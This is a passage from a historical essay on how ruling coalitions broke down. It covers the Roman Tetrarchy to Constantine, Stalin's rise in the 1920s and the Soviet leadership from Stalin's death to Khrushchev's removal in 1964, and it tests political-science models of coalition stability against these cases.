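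Galerius died of disease in 311, leaving four rulers. Daia rushed to seize Galerius's provinces in Asia Minor, and Licinius met him at the Bosporus with an army. They made peace on the water between them. Constantine then promised his sister Constantia to Licinius. Daia assumed the marriage was an alliance against him, so he secretly allied with Maxentius.

In 312 Constantine invaded Italy. Maxentius had the larger army and won at first. Lactantius says a crowd at the games in Rome then began shouting that Constantine could not lose. Maxentius went out to fight at the Milvian Bridge, just north of the city, and drowned in the Tiber as his men fled. Constantine found letters that Daia had sent to Maxentius.

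Daia attacked Licinius the following winter and lost all his pack animals on the march. Lactantius says Daia still had 70,000 men in Thrace, against barely 30,000 for Licinius. Daia was known for generous pay and Licinius for stinginess, so Daia expected Licinius's soldiers to join him and planned to use them against Constantine next. They fought for Licinius and won. Daia escaped disguised as a slave and died that summer at Tarsus, by poison according to Lactantius and by accident according to Eutropius.

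Constantine and Licinius now had nobody else to fear, and they stayed at peace for only about three years. Constantine attacked in 316 and won at Cibalae, in modern Croatia, taking most of the Balkans. They made peace and broke it again. In 324 Constantine defeated Licinius on land and at sea and became sole ruler. Licinius surrendered after Constantine swore to spare him, but Constantine had him killed at Thessalonica. Eutropius, who was not hostile to Constantine, says the emperor wanted to rule the whole world.

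### Why the arrangement failed

Diocletian's personal authority may partly explain why the Tetrarchy held together under him and failed after he left. His colleagues did not fight one another while he ruled, and his successors lost control little more than a year after his departure. But his authority did not last once he had no army. When Daia confiscated the property of Diocletian's daughter Valeria, by then Galerius's widow, and exiled her, Diocletian repeatedly asked for her return and Daia refused. Galerius had chosen Severus, Daia and Licinius much as Diocletian had chosen his colleagues, yet Daia defied him within months of Carnuntum. Diocletian evidently had an advantage that Galerius lacked, perhaps twenty years of success.

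The soldiers' preference for sons helps to explain the events of 306. Constantius's army chose his son Constantine, and Maximian's old army deserted to his son Maxentius. But the Praetorians who backed Maxentius were also protecting their jobs, and Daia and Licinius kept their armies loyal without having famous fathers. Soldiers' loyalty to a ruler's family was strongest where it matched their own interests. Diocletian had no son, which may have led him to underestimate this loyalty.

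Differences in army size do little to explain who won. If Lactantius is right, the smaller force won in both 312 and 313, though he believed God had decided both battles and so had a motive to exaggerate the odds. Still, soldiers deserted Severus and Galerius in Italy, which shows that a large army was of limited use to an emperor who could not count on its obedience.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, four near-equal rulers are unstable, but this is weak evidence about the Tetrarchy, because Diocletian's four were far from equal and the first challenge to their successors came from two men outside the group. The four rulers of 311 probably fit the model's assumptions better, and they did lose a member within about a year. But under the model the remaining three should then have been safe from one another, and they were at war within months.

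The exclusion of Constantine and Maxentius best explains the breakdown of 306. Both had a claim to rule that soldiers understood, and neither held an office he could lose by rebelling. Diocletian and Galerius had kept Constantine at court, more or less as a hostage according to Waldron, and he became dangerous only when he reached his father's army. Appointing him and Maxentius in 305 might have prevented both revolts, though this would have disappointed Galerius's candidates, who had no armies yet.

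By 311 Constantine, Licinius and Daia were all recognised emperors, so exclusion cannot explain the later wars. None of them trusted the others to stay within their borders, and nobody was left with the standing to settle their disputes.

Constantine dropped the idea of choosing colleagues on merit and appointed his sons as Caesars. He had the eldest, Crispus, put to death within two years of defeating Licinius. When he died in 337, he left the empire to three other sons and a nephew. Soldiers soon killed the nephew, and one son died in 340 while attacking another. A usurper's supporters killed the second son in 350. The third, Constantius II, defeated the usurper and was ruling alone by 353.

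## Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev, 1922 to 1929

The men who competed to succeed Lenin fought in committees and at party congresses, where the votes of party officials decided the outcome. None of them used soldiers against the others, although Trotsky ran the army.

In principle, authority in the Communist Party came from below. Provincial organisations elected delegates to a party congress, the congress elected a Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the Politburo, which took the main decisions. A Secretariat did the administrative work. Stalin took charge of the Secretariat in April 1922 with the new title of General Secretary. Trotsky and several historians credit Zinoviev with getting him the job.

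The post of party secretary looked dull. The French communist Boris Souvarine describes earlier secretaries who filed documents, sent out circulars and did not encroach on the Central Committee's authority. Siegelbaum, in *Lenin's Succession*, adds that Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance and speaking ability people expected of the party's leader.

### Three against Trotsky

Lenin had the first of three strokes in May 1922. Trotsky, who had built the Red Army and still headed it, was the most famous of his possible successors. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin allied to stop him. Zinoviev controlled the party in Petrograd, which became Leningrad in 1924, and led the Communist International, the organisation of communist parties around the world. Kamenev led the party in Moscow, and Stalin ran the party's Secretariat. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the weaker members combine against the strongest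 in the same way.

In late 1923 Trotsky published a series of articles demanding that party members elect all their committees and that higher bodies stop appointing local officials. Forty-six other members had made similar complaints that October. Kamenev himself was attacking the party apparatus two years later, but according to *Documents of the 1923 opposition* he defended it strongly at a Moscow meeting on 11 December, when he answered the forty-six on behalf of the three allies.

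Some leaders were already uneasy about the Secretariat. In 1923 a group of them met in a cave near Kislovodsk, a spa town in the Caucasus, and drew up a plan to abolish the Politburo and have a Secretariat of Zinoviev, Trotsky and Stalin direct policy instead. Stalin (1925) told a party congress that he had turned the plan down and offered to leave quietly if they insisted. He was mocking his opponents, but the story suggests that they knew early on how much the Secretariat mattered.

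### Lenin's notes

In the notes now called *Lenin's Testament*, Lenin (1922) warned that the party might split, and thought relations between Stalin and Trotsky accounted for "a good half" of the danger. He wrote that Stalin had "acquired immense power" as General Secretary and might not use it cautiously, and that Trotsky was the ablest man on the Central Committee but too sure of himself. He wanted to enlarge the committee to between 50 and 100 members so that a quarrel among a few of them could not decide the party's future. On 4 January 1923 he added that Stalin was too rude for his post, and asked his comrades to find a way to replace him with somebody more tolerant, loyal and considerate.

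The historian Stephen Kotkin has questioned whether Lenin dictated the notes. Most historians think they reflect his views, and none of the Soviet leaders disputed them at the time.

Another stroke ended Lenin's political career in March 1923, and he died the following January. The Central Committee heard Lenin's notes in May 1924, just before the Thirteenth Party Congress. Stalin offered to resign, but Zinoviev and Kamenev helped keep him in office. The leaders withheld the notes from the full congress but let the heads of the provincial delegations hear them.

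Zinoviev and Kamenev still needed Stalin against Trotsky. In his notes, Lenin had called Stalin and Trotsky the two outstanding leaders of the Central Committee, so removing Stalin would have helped Trotsky. The notes also embarrassed Zinoviev and Kamenev, who had opposed the seizure of power in October 1917. Lenin wrote that their opposition had been no accident, though he asked the party not to hold it against them.

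Trotsky kept quiet as well, apparently because he did not want to seem divisive so soon after Lenin's death. Together, he, Zinoviev and Kamenev could probably have used Lenin's authority to remove Stalin that month. They formed an alliance only two years later, when they had much less power.

### The quarrel over amputation

In November 1924 Trotsky published an essay reminding the party of what Zinoviev and Kamenev had done in 1917. The Leningrad committee called for his expulsion from the party, and Zinoviev and Kamenev then demanded that he leave the Politburo. Stalin and the majority of the Central Committee refused both demands. In January 1925 they removed Trotsky as head of the war ministry but let him keep his Politburo seat.

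Stalin later explained that the "method of amputation" was infectious: "today you amputate one limb, tomorrow another". The weaker plotter in Acemoglu and colleagues' model reasons in much the same way. Stalin may have meant it, but keeping Trotsky in the Politburo also suited him. It made him look moderate and left Trotsky with a fresh grievance against Zinoviev and Kamenev, who had tried to throw him out.

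With Trotsky weakened, the three had little to hold them together. Since 1921 the New Economic Policy had let peasants sell their surplus grain. In April 1925 Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, told them, "Enrich yourselves", which horrified communists who feared a new class of rich farmers. Zinoviev (1926), in *Speeches to the 14th Party Congress*, said the real disagreement began with this slogan, whereas Stalin traced it to the argument over Trotsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev also rejected "socialism in one country", Stalin's doctrine that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions abroad.

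The two sides also fought over the means of reaching party members. Zinoviev proposed a political magazine based in Leningrad, and the majority banned it. When the Leningrad youth league tried to hold what was nearly a national conference, the Central Committee had the league's leader removed. It also refused to print an article against Bukharin by Nadezhda Krupskaya, Lenin's widow, but it also withheld Bukharin's reply. Zinoviev controlled only Leningrad and its newspaper, *Leningradskaya Pravda*, and the majority was determined to confine him to them. Kamenev had lost his base in Moscow, where Nikolai Uglanov, who sided with Stalin, now led the party.

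On 15 December 1925, shortly before a party congress, Stalin and several colleagues offered Zinoviev and his allies a truce. Members of the Politburo would not speak against one another at the congress. One Leningrad official would join the Secretariat and another the staff of the party's main newspaper. In return, *Leningradskaya Pravda* would get a new editor acceptable to the Central Committee. Zinoviev and his allies refused. The deal would have given them two minor posts in Moscow but weakened their control of the Leningrad newspaper, their most useful asset.

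### The Fourteenth Congress

The Fourteenth Congress opened on 18 December with 665 voting delegates. Zinoviev gave a rival report. Bukharin (1926) replied for the majority in *Response to Report by Comrade Zinoviev*, criticising Zinoviev for opposing the Central Committee without offering concrete proposals.

In his speech on 21 December, translated as *Kamenev on Stalin* (1925), Kamenev objected that the Secretariat was settling policy before the Politburo could discuss it. He wanted an all-powerful Politburo and a Secretariat that only carried out its decisions. "We are against creating a theory of the 'Chief'," he said, and over growing noise he added that Stalin could not unite the old Bolshevik leaders. Delegates stood and cheered for Stalin, while those from Leningrad applauded Kamenev. Someone shouted, "And who do you propose?" just before the chairman called a recess.

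Kamenev had no answer, because he opposed having any chief and so could hardly name one. But his argument about the Secretariat now looked like a personal attack, and nearly every official speaker after him treated it as one. His argument also conflicted with his defence of the same apparatus in 1923, when it was working against Trotsky.

Stalin could safely defend collective leadership because he was winning the votes. He replied that the Politburo already had full powers and that leading the party "otherwise than collectively is impossible". He said the party wanted unity and would achieve it with Kamenev and Zinoviev if they were willing, and without them if not. According to a London report in the Manawatu Standard's *Split in Soviet* (1925), 65 delegates rejected appeals for unanimity and voted against the resolution approving the Central Committee's work. The resolution also banned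 open discussion of the dispute.

Kamenev dropped from full to alternate member of the Politburo, and Vyacheslav Molotov and Mikhail Kalinin, who had signed Stalin's offer of a truce, became full members. Zinoviev kept his seat but soon lost control of Leningrad. Stalin's supporters took the empty seats, so the Politburo, unlike Tullock's junta, did not shrink.

### Three defeats and their allies

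Trotsky had kept silent throughout 1925, even in closed meetings, as Cliff recounts in *Split in the Troika*. In 1926 he joined Zinoviev and Kamenev in the United Opposition. Two years of insults made the partnership awkward, and it came too late to threaten Stalin seriously. Trotsky no longer controlled the army, Zinoviev no longer controlled Leningrad, and the party had banned organised factions since 1921, so recruiting supporters could count as an offence.

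That July, Zinoviev lost his Politburo seat at a joint session of the Central Committee and the party's disciplinary commission. Trotsky and Kamenev had lost theirs by the end of October. Bukharin joined the attack on them with *The Party and the Opposition Block* (1926), and his standing rose as theirs fell. In October 1927 Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev lost their places on the Central Committee. They demonstrated on 7 November, the tenth anniversary of the revolution, and five days later the party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev. The Fifteenth Congress expelled Kamenev in December.

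| Period | Main targets | Stalin's main partners | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 to January 1925 | Trotsky | Zinoviev, Kamenev | Trotsky lost the war ministry but stayed in the Politburo. |
| 1925 | Zinoviev, Kamenev | Bukharin, Alexei Rykov | Zinoviev lost Leningrad, and Kamenev became an alternate. |
| 1926 to 1927 | Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev | Bukharin, Rykov | All three lost their seats and then their party membership. |
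| 1928 to 1930 | Bukharin, Rykov | Molotov, Kliment Voroshilov | Both lost their main posts. |

Within weeks of the last expulsions, Stalin turned against the policy he and Bukharin had defended. In January 1928 he went to Siberia to oversee the seizure of grain from richer peasants. Bukharin and Rykov, the head of government, were outraged. Stalin then demanded collective farms and much faster industrial growth, a programme close to the one the expelled opposition had favoured.

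That summer Bukharin approached Kamenev, whom he had helped to defeat, and told him that Stalin "changes his theory according to whom he needs to get rid of". Stalin soon learned of the meeting and used it as evidence that Bukharin was organising a faction. The rest of the Politburo sided with Stalin, and Bukharin lost his seat in November 1929. Rykov lost the premiership to Molotov a year later.

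No rival in the Politburo now had a power base of his own. The Central Committee still met and could in principle have dismissed Stalin, so whether he was already beyond removal in 1929 is debatable. His treatment of the losers suggests that his power was still growing, and by 1940 the collapse into one-person rule was certainly complete. Zinoviev and Kamenev admitted their mistakes and regained their party membership in 1928, along with middling government jobs, but Stalin had them shot in 1936. He had Bukharin and Rykov shot in 1938, and an assassin killed Trotsky in Mexico on his orders in 1940.

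### How much the Secretariat controlled

The usual explanation for Stalin's victory is his control of appointments. Harris (2009) describes this theory, sometimes called the "circular flow of power", in *Stalin as General Secretary*, but doubts it. According to the theory, the Secretariat appoints a provincial party secretary and keeps him in his job. He makes sure that his province sends reliable delegates to the congress. The delegates elect a Central Committee that supports the General Secretary, who goes on appointing provincial secretaries.

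Each turn of the circle would have strengthened Stalin, which could explain how an administrator overtook more famous men. He also had many posts to fill, because the party grew from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The historian Pierre Broué reports that a recruitment drive in Lenin's memory raised membership by half in one year. The introduction to Zinoviev's minority report, *Zinoviev on State Capitalism* (1925), takes the usual view that Stalin's dominance in the party organisation decided the Fourteenth Congress.

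Harris's archival research suggests that the Secretariat was much less capable. In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (2017), he finds that its staff could barely cope and mostly assigned officials "completely blindly", a phrase from one of its own records. He finds very little evidence that Stalin chose people for their loyalty to him.

Harris thinks provincial secretaries had good reasons to oppose Trotsky. They were trying to rebuild local government after years of war and famine, with few competent people. Feuds between officials often stopped work, and the usual remedy was to transfer them. Trotsky wanted to abolish the power to make these transfers and let members, many of them poorly educated, elect their own secretaries. Provincial officials expected this to cause chaos. They also complained that each round of the dispute disrupted their work, so they welcomed the majority's calls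 for unity and discipline.

This is a strong objection to the idea that Stalin packed the party with personal followers, but it is compatible with much of the mechanism. Even a secretary with no loyalty to Stalin could prefer a system in which ordinary members could not vote secretaries out. The Secretariat could also have assigned thousands of minor officials blindly while carefully choosing the few dozen provincial leaders who mattered most at a congress. Harris's general finding about appointments neither supports this possibility nor rules it out.

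Events in Leningrad suggest that whoever ran a province could control its delegates. Stalin told the congress that Zinoviev's organisation had dropped two officials, Komarov and Lobov, from its delegation because they would not oppose the Central Committee. Only a month earlier it had nominated Komarov as its first secretary, and members of the delegation called out that this was true. Zinoviev was evidently using the same methods as Stalin on a smaller scale, so his delegation's solid support is weak evidence of what Leningrad's communists thought.

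Bukharin's defeat is harder to explain by the officials' wish for stability. Harris applies his argument to the years before 1928, when the majority was promising steady recovery. After that, officials went along with Stalin's grain seizures and rushed industrialization. Many may have liked the new policy, since the old one had left the cities short of grain. Others may have thought resistance too dangerous by then.

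### What his partners failed to see

Zinoviev and Kamenev were more likely mistaken about who was strongest than short-sighted like the model's plotters, since both were about forty in 1924 and had long careers to lose. Anyone who judged strength by reputation would have worried about Trotsky before Stalin. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes Stalin as a politician who gained great power before he became famous. One long essay on the party's history up to Lenin's death did not mention him. In 1956 Khrushchev told a party congress that 99 per cent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924.

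But Zinoviev and Kamenev knew from Lenin's notes about Stalin's "immense power". Perhaps they thought they could still outvote him, and in early 1924 they may have been right. If so, they did not foresee how quickly his position would strengthen while they were busy with Trotsky. This fits Svolik's model, in which the leader gains power in small steps.

Bukharin had less excuse, because he had watched Stalin turn on two partners and helped him do it. But he cared about policy, which the models leave out. Zinoviev and Trotsky threatened the concessions to the peasants that Bukharin believed in, and Stalin protected those concessions until 1928. Bukharin was relying on Stalin not to change his mind, and had no way to hold him to the policy.

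Molotov and Voroshilov, who helped defeat Bukharin, broke the pattern by outliving Stalin. They had risen as his supporters and never been his equals, so he had less reason to fear them. Both were still among the country's leaders when he died in 1953, and they knew that helping a colleague remove his rivals could be dangerous.

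## The Soviet leadership after Stalin, 1953 to 1964

In his last months Stalin turned on some of the men who had helped him to power. At a Central Committee meeting in October 1952 he attacked Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, another veteran minister. He also replaced the Politburo with a larger body, the Presidium, and filled it with younger men. Historians generally believe he meant to destroy the older leaders but died before he could. On 5 March 1953, as he lay dying, his colleagues cut the Presidium to ten full members, dropped most of the newcomers and shared out the main posts. The rules required a party congress to approve these changes, but they did not wait for one.

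| Leader | Main post in March 1953 | Position at the end of March 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgy Malenkov | Premier | Manager of a power station in Kazakhstan |
| Lavrenty Beria | Minister of internal affairs | Dead since December 1953 |
| Vyacheslav Molotov | Foreign minister | Ambassador to Mongolia |
| Kliment Voroshilov | Head of state | Head of state |
| Nikita Khrushchev | Party secretary | First Secretary and premier |
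| Nikolai Bulganin | Defence minister | Out of office as premier |
| Lazar Kaganovich | First deputy premier | Manager of an industrial plant in the Urals |
| Anastas Mikoyan | Trade minister | First deputy premier |

Beria nominated Malenkov as premier, and Malenkov then announced the other appointments, so the two had evidently agreed on them beforehand. Lenin and Stalin had both been premier, and most people thought it was the top job. Malenkov was also a party secretary, but he gave up that post within days, which left Khrushchev in charge of the Secretariat. Molotov later recalled that Beria had suggested Khrushchev for this work, much as Zinoviev had once helped Stalin get the same job. Khrushchev had no ministry, and he did not get the title of First Secretary until September.

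The new leaders called their arrangement collective leadership, and at first they seem to have meant it. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), a study of power struggles in the Soviet Union and China, describes how Chinese hosts asked a Soviet delegation in 1954 who their country's top leader was. The delegates answered "collective leadership", and the Soviet ambassador said he didn't know. The Chinese guessed Bulganin, who was physically imposing and often spoke first. After Stalin's funeral, Malenkov had complained that the party newspaper printed his own speech more prominently than Beria's and Molotov's.

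### Beria and his files

Beria ran the atomic weapons programme, and his ministry controlled the political police, the leaders' bodyguards and troops of its own. He also tried to make himself liked. The day after Stalin's funeral he released Molotov's wife from prison, and he later cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother. He banned torture and reopened the Doctors' Plot, a case Stalin's police had invented against Kremlin physicians. According to *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, these popular measures harmed him because his colleagues feared they would make him too strong.

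Beria's colleagues objected to his use of the secret police to collect the facts for his proposals on Lithuania and Ukraine, which gave him a source of information that the party did not control. They accepted the proposals themselves, which were to appoint more local people, and Khrushchev wrote a similar memorandum about Latvia in June 1953. Several memoirs say that Beria fell because he was ready to give up on socialism in East Germany, where workers rioted that month, but declassified documents show that his position was close to Molotov's.

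The ministry's archives also held evidence of what each leader had done under Stalin. Khrushchev had run Ukraine during years of mass repression, and Beria reported to the Presidium that up to 500,000 Ukrainians had been arrested, exiled or killed. Beria had arrested a former police investigator who could incriminate both Malenkov and Khrushchev, and he wanted to arrest one of Malenkov's protégés. Bulganin later said that the Presidium had found recordings of himself and four other leaders in Beria's possession.

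Beria may never have intended to use this material. He denied ordering the eavesdropping, and a former subordinate recalled him ignoring a memo that accused Malenkov of plagiarising a tsarist minister. But he could not prove that he would not use the files, and his colleagues had all seen the harm such files could do.

By his own account, Khrushchev did much of the recruiting against Beria. When Khrushchev visited, Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev kept quiet about the plot. Khrushchev said that Kaganovich asked who else was in favour and agreed once told they had a majority, but Kaganovich denied having asked. If Khrushchev's version is right, Kaganovich had only Khrushchev's word for what the others would do. Mikoyan was more hesitant, but he was alarmed to hear that Beria had threatened to remove Bulganin from the defence ministry.

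Beria's colleagues had him arrested at a Presidium meeting in the Kremlin on 26 June 1953. No official transcript has been found, and the accounts conflict. In one of Khrushchev's versions, Malenkov lost his nerve, skipped the vote and pressed a hidden button to summon the officers waiting next door. In another, Khrushchev proposed the arrest, everyone voted for it and he gave the order himself. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only to remove Beria as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry, and Mikoyan said he had agreed to nothing more. When Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko came in with other officers, several members jumped to their feet. Zhukov told them to relax and sit down. He later said that some had apparently thought it was a military coup.

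The officers held Beria in a side room until about midnight, when thirty armed men replaced the Kremlin guards. They drove him to a garrison and later moved him to an underground bunker. Two tank divisions entered Moscow, and troops surrounded his ministry's buildings. The commander of the Moscow military district, who supported Beria, was at an exercise that Zhukov had suggested to keep him away. Malenkov admitted four years later that without the soldiers he and Khrushchev had been "without power or means".

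Under party rules, only the Central Committee could dismiss Beria, and he had a right to be present when it discussed him. Its members learned of his arrest afterwards, and the plotters kept him away from the committee's July meeting. He wrote from his cell that he and Khrushchev had always been great friends, and he seems to have been shocked. That December a court of eight judges, including Moskalenko, who had helped to arrest him, sentenced him to death.

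No reliable evidence shows that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later called the story "foolishness, but we believed it", and said they had no time to find out whether he was guilty. Beria's control of the police was his colleagues' strongest reason to attack him, even though it should have deterred them.

### The three who should have been safe

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use Beria's fall to illustrate their model. They imagine a Politburo of five with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, in which Stalin has 20 and Beria 10. This group is stable while Stalin lives. The other four could expel him by 22 to 20, but Beria refuses to join because the three weakest would expel him next, and the plot fails without him. Stalin cannot find partners to expel anyone either, because he would overpower the rest of any smaller group. Once Stalin dies, the three weakest expel Beria and form a stable group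 of their own.

The example correctly predicts that Beria would be the victim. It also implies that he needed Stalin alive more than anyone else did. Yet Molotov claimed that Beria had hinted to him about having killed Stalin. If that was true, Beria badly misjudged his own position. He should at least have seen the danger once Stalin was dead, if the model is right.

But Acemoglu and his colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate an outcome they already knew, and the numbers make Stalin too weak. By 1940 the other Soviet leaders could not have removed him even if they had all wanted to. Representing that would require giving him a power above 22, and with that much power he would expel all four of the others in the model. In October 1952 the real Stalin seems to have been starting to do something similar.

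The period after Beria's arrest is a better test, because the remaining three leaders should have stayed together, almost regardless of which three one picks from Malenkov, Khrushchev, Molotov and Bulganin. But Malenkov lost the premiership within twenty months, and Molotov lost the foreign ministry in 1956. By the spring of 1958 Khrushchev had defeated Malenkov, Molotov and Bulganin.

### Khrushchev overtakes Malenkov

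In August 1953 Malenkov promised the public more food and consumer goods, and lower taxes on farming. Peasants began calling an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii", and his colleagues accused him of seeking "cheap popularity". He was a conciliatory chairman who rarely interrupted anyone, and Khrushchev's son thought his father disliked how easily Malenkov gave way. The historian Elena Zubkova, whom Torigian quotes, finds no disagreement of principle between Malenkov and Khrushchev. Malenkov's critics made more use of his long partnership with Beria. In February 1955 Bulganin replaced him as premier, and Zhukov took over the defence ministry from Bulganin.

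Molotov helped to bring Malenkov down and wanted Khrushchev to become premier in his place. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a weaker partner would have refused to help. Molotov admitted long afterwards that he should not have rushed to criticise Malenkov, and said, "Khrushchev tricked me." He had less excuse than Zinoviev and Kamenev, since he had watched Stalin do the same to them and had taken one of the vacant seats.

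Molotov may have thought the risk was small because Malenkov kept his seat and vote in the Presidium. But Khrushchev was gaining strength outside it. Between March 1953 and February 1956 he replaced 45 of the 84 first secretaries who ran republics and provinces directly under the Central Committee. He also gave regional committees more control over budgets and staff. Regional secretaries held a large share of Central Committee seats, so he was building support in the body that elected the Presidium, as Stalin had done in the 1920s.

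The political police, which had protected Beria for years, also came under closer party control. In 1954 the leaders created a new security service, the KGB, as a committee rather than a ministry because they thought the party could supervise a committee more closely. Its first chairman, Ivan Serov, was an ally of Khrushchev.

Molotov was Khrushchev's next target. At a Central Committee meeting in July 1955, Khrushchev and his supporters attacked him over relations with Yugoslavia. The next year Khrushchev removed him from the foreign ministry, although five colleagues argued that he should stay at least a little longer. Even Serov wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev was becoming quarrelsome and wanted everything settled quickly, his own way.

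### Four days in June 1957

On 19 May 1957 Khrushchev complained about Molotov at a gathering of writers and other intellectuals, many of them not party members. Kaganovich wrote that this turned most of the Presidium against Khrushchev, and Mikoyan, who stayed loyal, also considered it a turning point. Khrushchev's opponents feared that he would do it again on their joint trip to Leningrad for its 250th anniversary. They wanted to abolish his post as First Secretary or at least to take turns chairing the Presidium.

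Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, reconstructs what happened next, mainly from speeches at the Central Committee meeting that followed. On Tuesday 18 June several ministers met without Khrushchev to agree a plan. Over lunch they pressed him to call a Presidium meeting that afternoon, supposedly to discuss speeches for Leningrad. Two of his supporters were out of town, so he and Mikoyan faced six opponents. Bulganin had sent Zhukov, a candidate member of the Presidium without a vote, to his troops some 65 kilometres away to keep him out of the meeting.

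Shortly before the meeting began, Mikoyan whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva, the head of the Moscow party, that the others were plotting something. She told Leonid Brezhnev, another candidate member, that they had to fetch Zhukov. Accounts differ over which of them telephoned him. Zhukov said he drove back at 120 kilometres an hour. He and Mikoyan then insisted on waiting for the absent members before voting. Khrushchev and Bulganin were due at a reception that evening, and Furtseva said she had an engagement at six. Bulganin reluctantly adjourned the meeting.

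When the full Presidium met on Wednesday, the majority against Khrushchev was seven to four. His supporters stalled, with Furtseva reportedly speaking for up to six hours, while military aircraft and KGB cars brought Central Committee members to Moscow from as far away as Kyrgyzstan. On Friday about twenty of them got into the building and demanded that the whole committee decide. According to a CIA report, Serov helped them get in. The majority gave in. Mikoyan said that two or three more hours might have changed the outcome.

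Seven votes out of eleven should have been enough to remove Khrushchev, but Zhukov refused to accept the decision. His opponents were clearly afraid that he would arrest them. When the delegation arrived on Friday, some of these opponents shouted that tanks would be next.

Zhukov had doubts about Khrushchev too. He admitted that during the crisis he had suggested replacing the post of First Secretary with a "secretary of general issues", which would have kept Khrushchev in office with less power. According to Dmitri Shepilov, the one candidate member who sided with the majority, Zhukov also passed Bulganin a note proposing a stern reprimand for Khrushchev. The majority might have won real limits on Khrushchev's power by accepting such a compromise, but they were trying to remove him.

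### The plenum and the losers

The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June. Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's terror and read out what they had written on a condemned army commander's plea for his life. Members shouted "Butchers!" Khrushchev was vulnerable over his own record in Ukraine, but his ally Serov now controlled the police files.

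Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman treats the meeting as a formality, since Khrushchev's rivals had already lost. Brown thinks the result was less certain. Many ministers and retired officials in Moscow sat on the committee, and Khrushchev's son wrote that his father feared some of them might change sides. Most of the people Khrushchev later promoted spoke near the end, which also suggests caution. He may not have wanted to reveal too soon how many of his supporters he meant to bring into the leadership.

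The official transcript understates how much help Khrushchev needed. Its editors, who included Brezhnev, cut more than three dozen of Zhukov's remarks. Brezhnev had first said that calling Zhukov was Furtseva's idea, but the editors changed his account to make it seem that he and Furtseva had decided together.

The Central Committee expelled Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich and Shepilov and condemned them as an "anti-party group". Bulganin and Voroshilov kept their posts for the time being, which helped hide from the public that most of the Presidium had opposed Khrushchev. Khrushchev then enlarged the Presidium from eleven full members to fifteen, nearly all of them his supporters. Furtseva, Brezhnev and Zhukov were among the new full members.

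Khrushchev did not have his defeated rivals killed. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, a posting much like the one in Australia that Tullock had joked about, and lived until 1986. Malenkov died in 1988 and Kaganovich in 1991. The whole leadership had agreed since 1953 that Stalin's purges must never return, and Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress in February 1956. He could hardly have shot his former colleagues a year later without discrediting himself. But sparing them also gave later conspirators less to fear, because it showed that a failed plotter could expect to lose his job but keep his life.

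### Zhukov's dismissal and the premiership

Zhukov had twice helped to decide who ruled the country, and Khrushchev had good reason to fear that he would do so again. Zhukov recalled that Khrushchev told him in June 1957, "I will never forget that," but in October Khrushchev dismissed him. At the Central Committee meeting that approved the dismissal, one speaker reminded Zhukov that he had once suggested removing the First Secretary.

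In March 1958 Khrushchev replaced Bulganin as premier while remaining First Secretary. Stalin had also led both the party and the government from 1941.

### Whether rules or force decided

Charles Bohlen, who had recently finished a term as American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in October 1957 that Khrushchev's victory showed collective leadership to be "a reality and not a fiction". He saw no evidence that anyone had used or threatened force, and thought that policy disputes had turned into a power struggle, as they do in every government. Many political scientists similarly argue that in dictatorships a known group of people chooses the leader, rivals compete for its support with policies and favours, and the army and police enforce the result.

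Torigian calls this view the economic model and says that Bohlen was "almost completely wrong". He argues that the rules in such regimes are too vague and too easy to ignore to settle a contest, so personal prestige and compromising information matter more than policy. Rivals fight over which body gets to decide, and the army and police can choose whose orders to obey. He calls this kind of politics "a knife fight with weird rules". He thinks the rules still have some effect, since leaders avoid shooting one another at meetings and try to make their victories look legal.

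Beria's fall fits this account closely. His colleagues shared most of his policies, kept him from the body that had the right to judge him and used soldiers to arrest him. The events of June 1957 are harder to classify. Torigian makes a good case that policy differences were small. Molotov, often portrayed as an unrepentant Stalinist, ran the commission that cleared many of Stalin's victims, and it stopped work for a long time after he left. In March 1957 he criticised Khrushchev's plan to hand industry to regional councils, but he said he wanted only corrections, and even some of Khrushchev's supporters thought the reform was rushed.

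But the Central Committee did choose the winner, and Khrushchev had spent four years giving its regional members jobs and powers. Torigian accepts that this supports the economic model, but argues that Khrushchev could not count on the committee's support because many other members were Moscow officials who stood to lose from the industrial reform. He also argues that Khrushchev broke with established practice more blatantly than his opponents did, since the committee had never overturned a Presidium majority.

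This last argument is weaker than it looks. Torigian, discussing Beria's arrest, points out that the party's constitution gave the Central Committee power over appointments and let the Presidium only make recommendations. The same rule applied in 1957, so although custom favored Khrushchev's opponents, he was right to ask the Central Committee to decide.

The written rule would have been of little use to Khrushchev without Zhukov and Serov, because the majority would probably have dismissed him before the Central Committee could meet. He also needed the support of the members Zhukov's planes brought in, and his appointments and favours help to explain why they gave it.

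### October 1964

The new Presidium owed Khrushchev a great deal, but he kept giving its members reasons to worry. In 1962 he split most provincial party committees into separate bodies for industry and farming, which weakened the regional secretaries who had supported him in 1957. Torigian (2022) argues in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* that Khrushchev was still exceptionally powerful in 1964, and that his deputies moved against him because they feared he was about to replace them. Svolik's model allows for such a pre-emptive attack.

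Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea in October 1964 when Brezhnev telephoned and asked him to return for a Presidium meeting. His colleagues spent two days criticising him, among other things for violating collective leadership. On 14 October the Central Committee approved his retirement. He could not appeal to its members as he had in 1957, because the plotters, who included the KGB head Vladimir Semichastny, had already sounded out many of them. Khrushchev lived on a pension until his death in 1971.

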